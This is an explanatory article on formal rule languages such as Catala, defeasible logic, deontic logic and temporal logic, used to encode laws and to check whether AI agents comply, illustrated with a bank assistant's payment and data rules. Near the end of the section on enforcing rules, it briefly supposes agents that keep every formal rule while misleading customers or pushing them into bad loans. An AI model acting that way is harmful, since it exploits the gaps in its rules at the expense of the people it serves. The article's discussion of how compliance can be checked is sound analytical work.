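# Formal rule languages for AI alignment and legal compliance: what they can express and what can be checked

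## What it means to write rules in a formal language

A formal language has an exactly defined grammar and meaning, so a program can work out what follows from a text written in it. Programming languages and the notation of mathematical logic are both formal languages. Lawyers and computer scientists have tried for more than sixty years to state legal rules in such languages, and since 2018 several governments have taken up the idea under the name "rules as code". Companies and researchers now want to apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that query databases, send messages or move money without a person approving each step. They hope that a computer can apply and check the rules while an auditor can still read them. But the more kinds of rule a language can state, the less a program can prove about rules written in it, and the harder they may be to read.

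Take a library that charges for late books. In a simple formal language its rule might be one line:

`fee_due(Loan) if days_late(Loan) > 30`

The syntax of the language is its grammar, which determines what counts as a rule. Here, a rule is a conclusion, then the word "if", then a condition, and a program will reject a line without the "if". The semantics is the meaning the language gives each grammatical line. For example, "a loan incurs a fee if days late > 30" imposes a fee for a book 31 days late but not for one 30 days late. "Members pay a fee once a book is more than a month late" sounds like the same rule, but a librarian who applies it in February must decide whether "a month" means 30 days or the shorter calendar month.

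In the formal line, `fee_due` is a predicate, a basic yes-or-no statement that rules refer to, and `days_late` stands for a number. The computer treats both names as arbitrary labels. The line doesn't specify whether a day when the library is closed counts as a day late, so someone has to specify that in another rule of a different kind.

Here, a norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something, or that defines what counts as what. For example, "Members must pay the fee" imposes an obligation, while "A day on which the library is closed is not a day late" defines a term that other rules use. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives an example that combines a definition with a permission, in which signing a contract makes a person an employee and employees may enter the office. A program can chain the two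 rules to conclude that someone who has signed may enter. Keeping definitions separate also lets drafters update who counts as an employee by amending one definition, without changing every rule that mentions employees.

A rule written in English can contain ambiguities that a drafter would have to resolve in a formal grammar. Wiles cites a Maine overtime statute in which a missing comma decided a 2017 appeal, after which the dairy in the case settled with its drivers for $5 million. In a formal version, the drafter would have had to choose one reading and mark it with brackets or their equivalent, though that choice could still have been wrong.

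Loose wording is not always a defect. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, the legal scholar Diver argues that a legal rule is law partly because people must interpret it in context when they apply it, whereas a self-executing rule in code takes effect before anyone has interpreted it. In *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper, Mohun and Roberts (2020) concede that some laws, such as those against hate speech, are better left general, but they add that in a digital administration somebody ends up translating every rule into something precise anyway. Each side seems right about a different kind of rule, since a benefits office has to compute a figure for every applicant and a court hearing a hate-speech case does not.

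Formal rules are harder to distinguish from ordinary program code, since a program in a general-purpose language such as Python also has an exact syntax and semantics. Ordinary code lists steps, such as fetching the loan record, subtracting the dates, adding the fee, and sending the email, so the library's rule is mixed with instructions about databases and email. A formal rule in the sense of this field states only the condition and the conclusion, and a separate program, often called a rules engine, does the reasoning. The same rule can then serve several purposes, such as deciding a case, explaining the decision, or searching for a case in which two rules conflict. Some languages exist only for writing such rules, including Catala, which was designed for statutes.

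### What a language can state and what a machine can settle

The expressiveness of a rule language is the range of rules that can be written in it. Verifiability is the extent to which a program can settle questions with certainty, whether about a set of rules or about someone's compliance with it. A question is decidable if some program answers it correctly in finite time for every input.

Suppose an office with three employees and two files keeps a table of who may read each file and who may share it. The table has twelve yes-or-no entries, and rules govern how they may change. For example, a rule might let anyone who may share a file give a colleague the right to read it. The manager wants to know whether any sequence of changes could let Ben read the salary file. Twelve entries allow only 4,096 different tables, so a program can start from today's table, apply the rules to every table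 it reaches, and stop when it finds no new ones. The program always finishes with the right answer, so the question is decidable.

If the language also lets a rule create a new user account, over which other accounts can hold rights, the number of possible tables no longer has a limit. The search may then run for ever without finding a route for Ben or ruling one out. A chain of accounts, each created by the one before, can serve as a computer's memory, with the rights between neighbours as the stored symbols and the rules as the instructions. Someone could therefore translate any computer program into office rules under which Ben gets the salary file if and only if the program stops. We have known since Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no method can answer the manager's question for every set of office rules either.

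In 1976 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved this for a general model of access rights, under assumptions they thought surprisingly weak. They also found restricted cases in which the question is decidable, such as when each rule can make only one change to the table. Under that restriction, a rule can no longer create a file and make its creator the owner in one step.

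A question about rules is undecidable when no single program can answer it correctly for every set of rules. A program or a patient person can still find the answer for many particular sets. The undecidable question here is also about everything that might ever happen. If the manager only wants to know whether last week's changes followed the rules, a program can replay the log, which is still easy in the richer language. Even a decidable question can be impractical to answer. With fifty employees and a hundred files, the table has 10,000 entries, and the number of possible tables has more than 3,000 digits.

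*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) describes the same pattern in the languages that AI researchers use to store knowledge. Correct reasoning becomes much harder as a language becomes more expressive. However, adding a construct that only abbreviates something the language could already state does not make reasoning harder. Designers of rule languages therefore have to decide which constructs are useful enough to justify the added difficulty.

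### Where the rules come from

Statutes and regulations were the first rules that people tried to write in formal languages. Mohun and Roberts trace the ambition to a 1960 conference on law and electronics, and the best-known early result is a 1986 logic program for the British Nationality Act. The phrase "rules as code" is much more recent. It comes from New Zealand, where in early 2018 a government innovation lab brought together tax officials, policy analysts, legislative drafters and a software developer for three weeks to try to write two existing statutes, on local property tax rebates and on holidays, as both readable text and code.

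The New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) attributes errors in implementing rules to too many people translating the same rule. Policy staff hand an intention to drafters, drafters hand a text to agencies, and agencies hand business rules to programmers, each without full knowledge of the step before. The report's remedy is to write the human version and the "machine consumable" version together from the start. Machine consumable means in a form that software can act on, such as a calculation or the eligibility criteria for a benefit, and excludes web pages and searchable documents. The team found existing legislation hard to convert when nobody had written it with code in mind, and some legislation did not suit the method at all.

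The idea spread quickly, but practical use has grown more slowly. According to the Service Innovation Lab, which ran the exercise, the OECD chose it from more than 500 case studies for a report on global trends, and governments in New South Wales, Canada and the United States then ran their own exercises. In August 2026 GovCMS, the Australian government's platform for agency websites, announced rules as code as a service for all agencies. The service's first live use is a short checker that determines whether an agency may join the platform. Anyone can inspect the checker's rules, but they are very simple.

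Supporters disagree about the movement's purpose. Diver finds no settled definition and places the proposals on a scale, from tools that help drafters test a text to laws that a parliament would enact in code and a computer would enforce. Most of what governments have built falls well short of enacting law in code. Researchers writing for the New Zealand Law Foundation, who regard the topic as a revival of older research, oppose going that far. They argue that it would weaken the courts' role and give the executive too much power.

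Rules also come from an organisation's own procedures, such as spending limits, approval steps and restrictions on who may see which records. Software engineers call the machine-readable version "policy-as-code". AI agents have made it more urgent, because an agent can read a file, query a database and write a program within seconds, and may use data for purposes other than those it was collected for. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, began a project on this in September 2026. The ODI's *Machine-readable governance* raises questions that are still basic, such as whether existing vocabularies can express a rule that data may serve only its original purpose, and whether a system can enforce such a rule when an agent requests the data.

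Finally, AI developers write rules for how their models should behave, mostly in ordinary prose, and publish them under names such as "constitution" or "model spec". They use these rules in training to judge and correct a model's answers. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object that companies choose these principles with little public scrutiny, and propose law as a more legitimate source for them. They note that whoever writes the rules must also choose between a specification that the system will probably follow and a formal guarantee that it will comply.

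People want guarantees largely because nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its outputs. Wiles argues that we can govern such a system without that inspection by stating what it must, may and must not do, and then checking whether it complied, much as legal institutions do with people. The argument is strongest for rules about outward conduct, such as where a payment went. It is weaker where a rule depends on intent, as much of criminal law does, and Kolt and colleagues point out that such concepts may not apply to AI systems at all.

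### From a text to an enforced rule

Suppose a bank gives its customers an AI assistant that can read their accounts, write messages and make payments. The bank adopts four rules.

- **R1.** The assistant must not send a customer's personal data outside an approved list, unless this is needed to prevent serious harm.
- **R2.** It may transfer at most 1,000 euros a day to any one recipient.
- **R3.** Once the customer withdraws authority, it transfers nothing.
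- **R4.** If it makes a mistaken transfer, it must tell the customer within 24 hours.

Any bank employee would understand these rules, but each needs a feature that a very simple rule language would lack. R1 has an exception for "serious harm", a term that no list of cases will fully cover. R2 needs a running total, since two payments of 600 euros may each look harmless. R3 makes today's permission depend on something that may have happened months ago. R4 creates a duty only after something has gone wrong, and sets a deadline for fulfilling that duty. All four also depend on definitions that the bank has yet to write, such as what makes a transfer "mistaken".

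Between this English text and an assistant that keeps to it lies a chain of six links, and each raises its own question.

| Link | Question | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Do the rules cover what their authors care about? | Should there be a limit on the total for all recipients together? |
| Formal rules | Do they agree with an acceptable reading of the text? | Do the 24 hours in R4 run from the transfer, or from the moment someone notices the mistake? |
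| Human audit | Can a person who did not write the formal rules find the errors in them? | Would a compliance officer notice that the exception to R1 had slipped into R3? |
| Machine checks | What can a program prove about the rules before anyone uses them? | Can R4 require a message that R1 forbids, because the customer's own address is missing from the approved list? |
| Facts | Are the inputs true and complete? | Did the customer withdraw authority in an email that nobody recorded? |
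| Enforcement | Does anything keep the assistant within the rules? | Does the payment system block the transfer, or only log the breach afterwards? |

Formal rules must agree with the text, which is called faithfulness, but success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. A program might prove that the formal version of R2 never permits more than 1,000 euros a day. That proof does not protect the customer if the formal version counts a day in the wrong time zone, or if one recipient appears in the records under two names. Wiles considers tax software the clearest success of computational law so far, but it has the same weakness. Its arithmetic is reliable, and illegal results come mostly from people who manipulate how real events are classified in the accounts.

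Writing a rule in a formal language also does not enforce it. Wiles wrote a contract for an imaginary robot guard dog as executable rules, one of which requires the dog to stay within 200 metres of the house. Given a distance of 250 metres, the program correctly returns a violation, but the rule does not bring the dog back.

An omission in the source text can persist through all the later links. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that computers check each act of an AI agent against clauses written in advance, and it gives an example similar to the bank's. An agent that runs an online shop may be subject to a ceiling on the value of its deals and a list of approved trading partners. It can comply with both while its pricing misleads customers. The bank's assistant could likewise follow R1 to R4 exactly and still talk a customer into a bad loan, since none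 of the four rules mentions advice.

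## Exceptions and priorities between rules

The exception in the bank's rule R1 is in the same sentence as the prohibition it limits, but in a statute an exception may come pages after the rule. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code begins by exempting the profit people make when they sell their home from income tax. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for many married couples, and withdraw the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko observe in *Catala* (2021) that programmers usually write in the opposite order, with the most specific cases first and a catch-all at the end.

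Plain if-then logic has trouble with exceptions that are stated separately from the general rule. Suppose the library with the 30-day rule adds a second rule that children pay no late fees. A child who returns a book 40 days late then both owes and does not owe a fee, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. To avoid this, the drafter has to add "and the borrower is not a child" to the general rule. An exemption for hospital patients means editing that rule again, and if children must pay for late films, the condition about children needs a condition of its own. Eventually the whole policy is in one long rule that no longer matches any paragraph of the library's regulations.

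A program can do this rewriting. Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* gives an example from the British Nationality Act. Two subsections let a minister deprive people of citizenship, and a third forbids it unless the minister is satisfied about the public good. Kowalski's method adds this condition to both permissions. The resulting rules are easy to run, but Kowalski grants that the separate prohibition was a more natural way to state the law, so the rewriting doesn't help an auditor.

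Exceptions are a problem for classical logic because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. An exception requires removing a conclusion, as when the librarian learns that the borrower is a child and should no longer conclude that a fee is due. Several nonmonotonic logics allow this, and they differ in how they handle conflicts between rules.

### "Not provable" as "not": the British Nationality Act

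*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". Sadri did this in two months of 1983, without legal help, and produced about 500 rules. The team's microcomputer could hold only about 150 of them, so the demonstration covered how people acquire citizenship.

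Section 11 of the Act made certain people British citizens on the day it came into force, "subject to" a subsection that excluded some of them. In simplified form, the team wrote:

```
becomes_citizen(X) if citizen_of_UK_and_Colonies(X)
                   and right_of_abode(X)
                   and not prevented_by_11_2(X)
```

Here "not" means negation as failure, so the last condition holds if every attempt to prove `prevented_by_11_2(X)` fails. A drafter can add grounds for exclusion as separate rules about `prevented_by_11_2` without changing the general rule. However, the general rule must include a condition for exceptions from the start.

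Negation as failure treats whatever the program cannot show as false. That is reasonable where an act lists every case, but risky where another statute may contain a relevant provision. It also gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program must therefore fail to show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent, which puts one "not" inside another. If both mean "not provable" and nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot show that a parent qualifies, so it concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent and refuses the citizenship that the Act was meant to grant. The inner "not" has to mean that the statement is really false, which Prolog's rules could not express. The team worked around this by asking the user about the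 parents' status only if both parents were known.

If the parents turn up years later and neither qualifies, the ground for the child's citizenship disappears. Sergot and colleagues also found no provision in the Act for that case.

Other difficulties had less to do with exceptions. The Act refers to people who *would have* become citizens if they had not died, so the team had to write a second set of rules for people who had died. Under a later section, children could become legitimate when their parents married. This made parenthood depend on the date, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned a parent. They tested the program on only a limited number of people and never meant it to become a working system.

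*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) says that coding exceptions in logic programs is prone to "cumbersome circumlocutions", and that some researchers responded by designing languages with exceptions built in.

### Defeasible logic and the bank's first rule

Defeasible logic allows rules to conflict and uses a separate superiority relation to state which rule wins. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* combines this relation with facts, strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters. A strict rule's conclusion is certain whenever its conditions are, while a defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless contrary evidence defeats it. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. The superiority relation must not contain cycles.

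R1, the bank's ban on sending personal data outside the approved list, fits in four lines together with its exception for serious harm:

```
s1: contains_home_address(M)             →  personal_data(M)
r1: personal_data(M), outside_list(M)    ⇒  forbidden(M)
r2: needed_against_serious_harm(M)       ⇒  not forbidden(M)
r2 > r1
```

The thin arrow marks a strict rule, the double arrow marks a defeasible one, and "not" now means that a statement is actually false. `forbidden` is an ordinary predicate here, although fuller versions of the logic have special operators for duties and prohibitions. The encoding also assumes that someone has already decided whether a message is needed to prevent serious harm.

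A conclusion that follows from facts and strict rules alone needs no further argument. To prove any other conclusion, a program proceeds as follows:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for the conclusion whose conditions all hold.
2. Check that facts and strict rules alone do not establish the opposite.
3. Go through every rule for the opposite conclusion, including defeaters. Dismiss it if one of its conditions demonstrably cannot be proved. Otherwise, find a rule for the original conclusion that applies and is superior to it.

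Suppose the assistant is about to email a customer's home address to an accountant who is not on the list. Rule s1 makes the address personal data, so r1 applies. The only opposing rule is r2, and nothing in the facts or rules supports a claim of serious harm, so the program dismisses r2 and concludes that the message is forbidden.

Now suppose the customer types that she has chest pains, and the assistant is about to send her address to an ambulance service that is also missing from the list. Both r1 and r2 apply. The proof of `forbidden` fails because r1 is not superior to r2, and the proof of `not forbidden` succeeds because r2 is superior to r1. The exception does not require any change to r1.

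If the bank used the defeater arrow in r2, the exception would lift the ban without establishing that the message is allowed, so the program could prove the message neither forbidden nor allowed in the ambulance case. The assistant would then send the address if it blocks only messages proved forbidden, but withhold it if it sends only messages proved allowed. The bank could have meant either version by the English word "unless".

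A missing priority has a similar effect. Suppose the bank adds a rule r3 that forbids any message covered by a court's secrecy order, and does not rank it against r2. If the ambulance message falls under such an order, r2 and r3 block each other, and again neither conclusion follows until someone adds `r3 > r2` or `r2 > r3`. The program does not report the missing priority as an error.

In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in a version of this logic that adds duties. They included the exceptions that permit some copying for research, parody and news reporting.

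### Default terms in Catala

Catala takes its treatment of exceptions from another family, default logic, whose rules have the form "if *a* holds, and *b* is consistent with everything known, conclude *c*". In *A Logic for Statutes*, the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky argues that a version of default logic with priorities best fits the logical structure of statutes. The Catala project grew out of her analysis.

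The basic unit of Catala is the default term, which has three parts: a list of exceptions, a justification (the condition for the general rule) and a consequence (the value that the general rule gives). Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate it with an invented income tax. The normal rate is 20%, households earning at most $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%:

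`⟨ ⟨income ≤ $10,000 :- 10%⟩, ⟨children ≥ 3 :- 15%⟩ | true :- 20% ⟩`

The exceptions, each a small default term, come before the bar. The general rule comes after the bar, and its justification is "true" because the rule always applies.

| Household | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000, one child | None | 20% |
| $50,000, four children | Large household | 15% |
| $9,000, one child | Low income | 10% |
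| $9,000, four children | Both | Conflict: the program stops |

If no exception applies and the justification is false, the term returns an "empty" value. Any larger term that contains this term then treats it as an exception that does not apply, so exceptions can have their own exceptions. But a conflict between two exceptions halts the whole program, even if both would have given the same rate.

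That strictness is deliberate, since Merigoux and colleagues regard a conflict as a sign of a programming error or a flaw in the law. Catala's *Tutorial* advises programmers who find a conflict to call the lawyer on the team. In its fictional tax code, one article gives people without children a special formula and the next exempts anyone who earns less than $10,000, so a childless taxpayer below that threshold falls under both. The tutorial gives the exemption priority because it comes later and favours the taxpayer. The programmer records that decision by declaring the exemption an exception to the special formula.

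The cap in section 121 takes the same form. In Catala style:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Paragraph A covers couples who file a joint return. At least one spouse must have owned the home for two of the last five years, both must have lived in it for two of those years, and neither may have used the exemption for another recent sale. On a profit of $400,000, a single owner who meets the conditions excludes $250,000 and pays tax on $150,000. A couple covered by paragraph A can exclude up to $500,000, so they pay no tax on the profit. Without the word `exception`, both definitions would apply to the couple and the program would stop.

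If one spouse moved in only a year before the sale, paragraph A does not apply. Under the next paragraph, the couple's limit is the sum of the limits the spouses would have had "if such spouses had not been married". Those limits are $250,000 for one spouse and zero for the other, so the couple pays tax on $150,000. The British Nationality Act team had to write extra rules for hypotheticals of this sort. Catala groups its rules into "scopes", which work like functions, so a program can run the single-person rules once for each spouse and add the results.

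### The proofs, the bug and official use

The Catala compiler translates these texts, in several steps, into an ordinary programming language. Merigoux and colleagues checked the step they thought most delicate, the translation of default terms into standard code, with the proof assistant F\*, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They proved that the translated code reaches the same result as the original default term. The proof is about 3,500 lines long and took one person a month. They had expected to prove the usual theorem for such translations, that the new code follows the old code step by step, but it was false here, so they had to find a variant that was true.

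The proof does not cover the compiler that people run. It omits some features of the language, and the team wrote the compiler's version of this step separately, in about 100 lines, and compared it side by side with the proved version. The proof also does not establish whether the Catala text is faithful to the statute.

By 2021 the Catala team had encoded about 15% of section 121 and the whole calculation of French family benefits. The work on section 121 took four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers. The family benefits program covers 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders in about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. By 2024 there was also a program for French housing benefits, which had 19,655 lines and was the largest Catala program for real law at the time.

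The family-benefits team found an error in the French state's online benefits simulator. The team first ran test cases through its own program and the simulator, and the results agreed. It then read the simulator's source code, which is public as part of a project called OpenFisca, and found that the code had missed an exception to an exception. Under the Social Security Code, the income cap on family benefits does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. OpenFisca corrected the code after the team reported the error. The episode is good evidence that encoding a law closely makes people notice its exceptions, although a person found the mistake by reading code after the test cases had missed it. The error was in a simulator, and Merigoux and colleagues do not report that any family received a wrong payment.

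Official use has lagged behind the research. The documentation for version 1.1.0 of Catala still describes it as a research project whose compiler is unstable and lacks some features. The project won a French prize for interdisciplinary research in February 2026, as Université Paris-Saclay reported in *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026), but it remains unclear whether any authority uses the language to calculate real taxes or benefits. The French tax authority chose a different tool, Mlang, to modernise its income-tax software. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how Mlang compiles the rules in the authority's existing system. Public websites use another French rule language, Publicodes, to run several million simulations a month. One of these sites is a business guide from Urssaf, which collects social security contributions.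 The simulations give the public estimates, not binding decisions.

### What the reasoning costs

General default logic takes a lot of computation because conflicting defaults multiply the possibilities. If one default supports a conclusion and another supports its opposite, a reasoner may apply either, which gives two acceptable sets of conclusions. Thirty independent conflicts give more than a billion sets. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in all of them. Maher cites proofs that this is intractable even for very simple classes of defaults, meaning that no known method is fast on every set of rules in those classes.

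In defeasible logic, two opposing rules of equal strength block each other, so there is only one set of conclusions to work out. Maher proved that a program can find all of them in time proportional to the size of the rule set. This result holds for the propositional form of the logic, in which rules have no variables, so the bank would need a copy of its R1 rules for each message, which is manageable for a day's messages. If variables may range over infinitely many things, a program can still confirm every conclusion that follows, but it may run forever on one that does not. Prolog carries a similar risk, and Sergot and colleagues note that it sometimes loops endlessly even when the conclusion does follow.

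Catala avoids the computational complexity of general default logic by restricting what programmers can write. The programmer fixes every priority in the program text, and the language has no general recursion (rules that call themselves without limit), so a calculation cannot loop forever. The family-benefits program took about 150 milliseconds per household, or half a millisecond once compiled. Merigoux and colleagues dropped an early, more expressive design that compared priorities while the program ran, because it made the language nearly impossible to explain and the proof very hard, and no statute they had examined needed it.

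### Laws that are calculations in disguise

All this may work only for laws that are already calculations, a limit that Merigoux and colleagues accept for Catala. They built it for taxes, benefits, pensions and similar matters, which they call "algorithms in disguise" and where officials are not generally expected to exercise judgement. An AI agent also needs rules about what it must and must not do, but Catala only computes values. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes extending Catala with operators for duties and time, but these operators would not turn questions of judgement into calculations.

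Exceptions, however, have little to do with arithmetic. The British Nationality Act determines a person's status and the Copyright Act who may copy what, and researchers were able to encode the exceptions in both. Where such a law depends on a judgement, a person can supply it as an input, or the program can give a conditional answer. For example, the nationality program could output that Peter is a citizen provided that he is of good character. Even section 121 depends on whether a house was someone's "principal residence", and the Catala version takes the periods of residence as inputs.

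This reply seems right about the structure of rules, but Merigoux and colleagues go further and suggest that Catala captures the fundamentals of legal reasoning. Their evidence comes from the statutes of two countries, mostly on taxes and benefits, so it reveals little about how courts reason from earlier cases. A formal treatment of exceptions also helps more when the exceptions are what make a law difficult. Section 121 is difficult mainly because its exceptions are complicated, and a program can apply them once the dates and marital status are known. R1 has only one exception, which a compliance officer could apply without a computer. The hard part is deciding whether a particular message is needed to prevent serious harm, and the encoding takes that decision as an input.

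## Duties, breaches and deadlines

In the four-line version of R1, `forbidden` is a label that sorts messages into two groups. Nothing in those lines connects the label with what the assistant then does, so a program could not use them to tell whether anyone had broken the rule. Leaving out the "must" altogether causes worse trouble. Suppose the bank wrote R4, the duty to tell customers about mistaken transfers, as an ordinary if-then rule:

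`told(Customer, Transfer) if mistaken(Transfer)`

Given a mistaken transfer, the program derives that someone has told the customer. If the records show that nobody has, the rule and the records contradict each other. A real duty would still hold, because breaking a duty doesn't cancel it. The philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described the underlying difficulty in 1937. Logic is about which statements must be true if others are, but a command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false.

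### A cottage with a dog

Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of duties, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. `O p` means "it ought to be the case that p", and it is true if p holds in every ideal world, where everyone keeps all the rules. So if p is obligatory, anything p logically implies is obligatory too. Nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, since no world could then be ideal.

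The logic works until someone breaks a rule. The standard illustration is a pair of regulations for holiday cottages, which Wiles adapts from a 1996 paper by Prakken and Sergot:

- The cottage must not have a fence or a dog.
- If there is a dog, there must also be a fence and a warning sign.

Suppose the owner keeps a dog. Most readers would conclude that she has broken the first regulation and must now put up a fence and a sign. In standard deontic logic, the first regulation is `O not (fence or dog)`, which implies `O not fence`. The second is `if dog then O (fence and sign)`, and since there is a dog, `O fence` follows. The fence is both obligatory and forbidden, which is a contradiction.

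A drafter could instead put the operator in front of the whole second regulation, giving `O (if dog then fence and sign)`. That removes the contradiction, but the rule no longer imposes a duty on an owner who has a dog. No ideal world contains a dog, so the statement is trivially true, and so is `O (if dog then no sign)`.

Roderick Chisholm described such cases in 1963 and called the rules contrary-to-duty imperatives. R4 is one of them if the bank also forbids mistaken transfers. The assistant can truthfully tell a customer about its mistake only if it made one, so in this logic "the assistant ought to tell her about its mistake" implies that the mistake ought to happen. Many instructions about what an AI agent should do after an error are contrary-to-duty imperatives.

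### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair of a condition and a conclusion, such as `(dog, fence and sign)`, rather than as a statement that is true or false. The logic takes facts as input and outputs duties. If a duty contradicts one of the facts, someone has broken a norm.

In *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues describe a version of input/output logic for legal texts with three sets of pairs, for obligations, permissions and definitions. The definitions are applied first, and their results go into the other two sets along with the original facts. The second stage must not include the facts in its output as the first does, because everything that happened would then come out as obligatory.

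Given that there is a dog, the method for contrary-to-duty cases selects the largest groups of norms whose conclusions are compatible with the facts. The first regulation's conclusion, that there is no fence and no dog, conflicts with this fact, so the method excludes it. The second regulation remains, so the owner must put up a fence and a sign. A separate check still reports that she has broken the first regulation.

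However, this result depends on how the drafter divides the text. If "no fence" and "no dog" are two norms, only "no dog" contradicts the facts. "No fence" and "fence and sign" are each compatible with the dog but not with each other, so the method returns two alternative groups, and someone has to rank the norms, as with the priorities in R1.

The designer of such a logic also chooses which inferences to allow, and some that look harmless give bad results. Ordinary chaining of "you ought to exercise every day" and "if you exercise every day, you ought to eat heartily" gives even people who never exercise a duty to eat heartily. A repaired rule gives only the combined duty to exercise and eat heartily. Robaldo and colleagues also reject the inference from "a leads to x" and "b leads to x" to "a or b leads to x". Suppose two crimes each carry two years in prison, and John certainly committed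 one of them, but nobody can show which. The inference would give him two years in prison, but they argue that the law requires proof of a particular crime.

Robaldo and colleagues report that input/output logic is decidable, though intractable, when its conditions and conclusions are simple yes-or-no statements without variables. Contrary-to-duty reasoning, which works out what is required after a violation, adds to the computation. Wiles implemented most of the logic but left this reasoning out, even though he thinks it is where formal tools matter most.

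### Chains of fallback duties

The defeasible deontic logic that Witt and colleagues used for the Australian Copyright Act takes another approach. The conclusion of a rule can be a reparation chain, written C1 ⊙ C2 ⊙ C3. C1 is obligatory, C2 becomes obligatory if someone breaches C1, and C3 if someone breaches C2 as well. A drafter could write the cottage regulations like this:

```
c1:  ⇒O  not fence
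c2:  ⇒O  not dog ⊙ fence
c3:  ⇒O  not dog ⊙ sign
c2 > c1
```

The letter O on the arrow marks a rule that creates obligations. Without a dog, c1 forbids the fence and the second halves of c2 and c3 stay inactive. With a dog, c3 requires a sign, and c2 requires a fence and overrides c1.

A chain also implies that fulfilling the later duty makes up for the earlier breach, so a program can distinguish people who kept a rule, people who broke it and made amends, and people who broke it without making amends. Some rules work this way, such as a parking rule with a fixed penalty. But the cottage regulations do not state that a fence and a sign make the dog acceptable, and R4 does not imply that a mistaken transfer is acceptable if the assistant admits it within a day. A pair fits R4 better because it adds a duty without excusing the breach.

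### Time and data

In both of these logics, "tell the customer within 24 hours" could be a single label with no internal structure, so a program could not work out from it when the period ends or which customer the assistant must tell. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of research on checking business processes against rules, finds two main families of logic in use. One consists of deontic and defeasible logics, and the other of temporal logics, which describe how events may follow one another.

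Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) is a temporal logic that can also refer to clock times ("metric") and to particular people, files and amounts ("first-order"). Its formulas describe a log, which is a sequence of time-points. Each time-point has a timestamp and a set of events, such as `withdraws(Anna)`. NOT, AND, OR and IMPLIES have their usual meanings, FORALL means "for every", and EXISTS means "for at least one". The remaining operators move along the log. Here p and q stand for any formulas:

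| Operator | True at a time-point if |
|---|---|
| `PREVIOUS p` | p was true at the time-point just before |
| `NEXT p` | p is true at the time-point just after |
| `ONCE p` | p is true now or was true at some earlier time-point |
| `HISTORICALLY p` | p is true now and was true at every earlier time-point |
| `EVENTUALLY p` | p is true now or will be at some later time-point |
| `ALWAYS p` | p is true now and will be at every later time-point |
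| `p SINCE q` | q is or was true at some time-point, and p has been true at every one after it up to now |
| `p UNTIL q` | q is or will be true at some time-point, and p is true at every one from now until just before it |

An interval after an operator limits the period of time the operator covers. For example, `ONCE[0,7 days] p` means that p was true at some point in the past seven days.

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, illustrate the logic with the rule that any use of data was preceded by consent. With slightly different names, their formula is:

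```
ALWAYS (FORALL System, Item, Person, Purpose.
  uses(System, Item, Person, Purpose)
    IMPLIES ONCE consents(Person, System, Purpose))
```

Read aloud, this is "at all times, for every system, data item, person and purpose, if the system uses the person's item for that purpose, then the person has at some point consented to that system's using their data for that purpose". Because `ONCE` includes the present, consent at the same time-point as the use is early enough. The formula also lets consent last for ever, even if the person later takes it back. Degelo (2025), in *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language*, covers withdrawal by using `SINCE`. The same pattern works for the bank's rule R3, which bans transfers after a customer withdraws authority:

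```
ALWAYS (FORALL T, C.
  transfers(T, C)
    IMPLIES (NOT withdraws(C)) SINCE authorises(C))
```

The English sentence doesn't specify whether a customer who has withdrawn authority can grant it again. This version allows it. If the bank wants withdrawal to be final, the condition should be `NOT ONCE withdraws(C)`.

R4 needs an operator that looks forward, with a time limit:

```
ALWAYS (FORALL T, C.
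  mistaken_transfer(T, C)
    IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,24 hours] tells(C, T))
```

Whenever the assistant makes a mistaken transfer from a customer's account, it must tell that customer about the transfer within 24 hours. If the log records a mistaken transfer at 10:00 on Monday, the assistant has kept the rule if its first message to the customer about it was at 9:30 on Tuesday, but has broken it if that message was at 10:30.

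In this version the 24 hours run from the transfer. If nobody notices the mistake within that time, the assistant is in breach before anyone could have acted. The bank can replace `mistaken_transfer` with `notices_mistake`, but then a mistake that nobody notices never creates a duty. If the log's timestamps record only whole hours, a message sent 24 hours and 59 minutes after the transfer can count as on time. A program that reads the log can confirm compliance as soon as the message goes out, but it cannot report a breach until the 24 hours are over. Whether a program could also make the assistant send the message is a separate question of enforcement.

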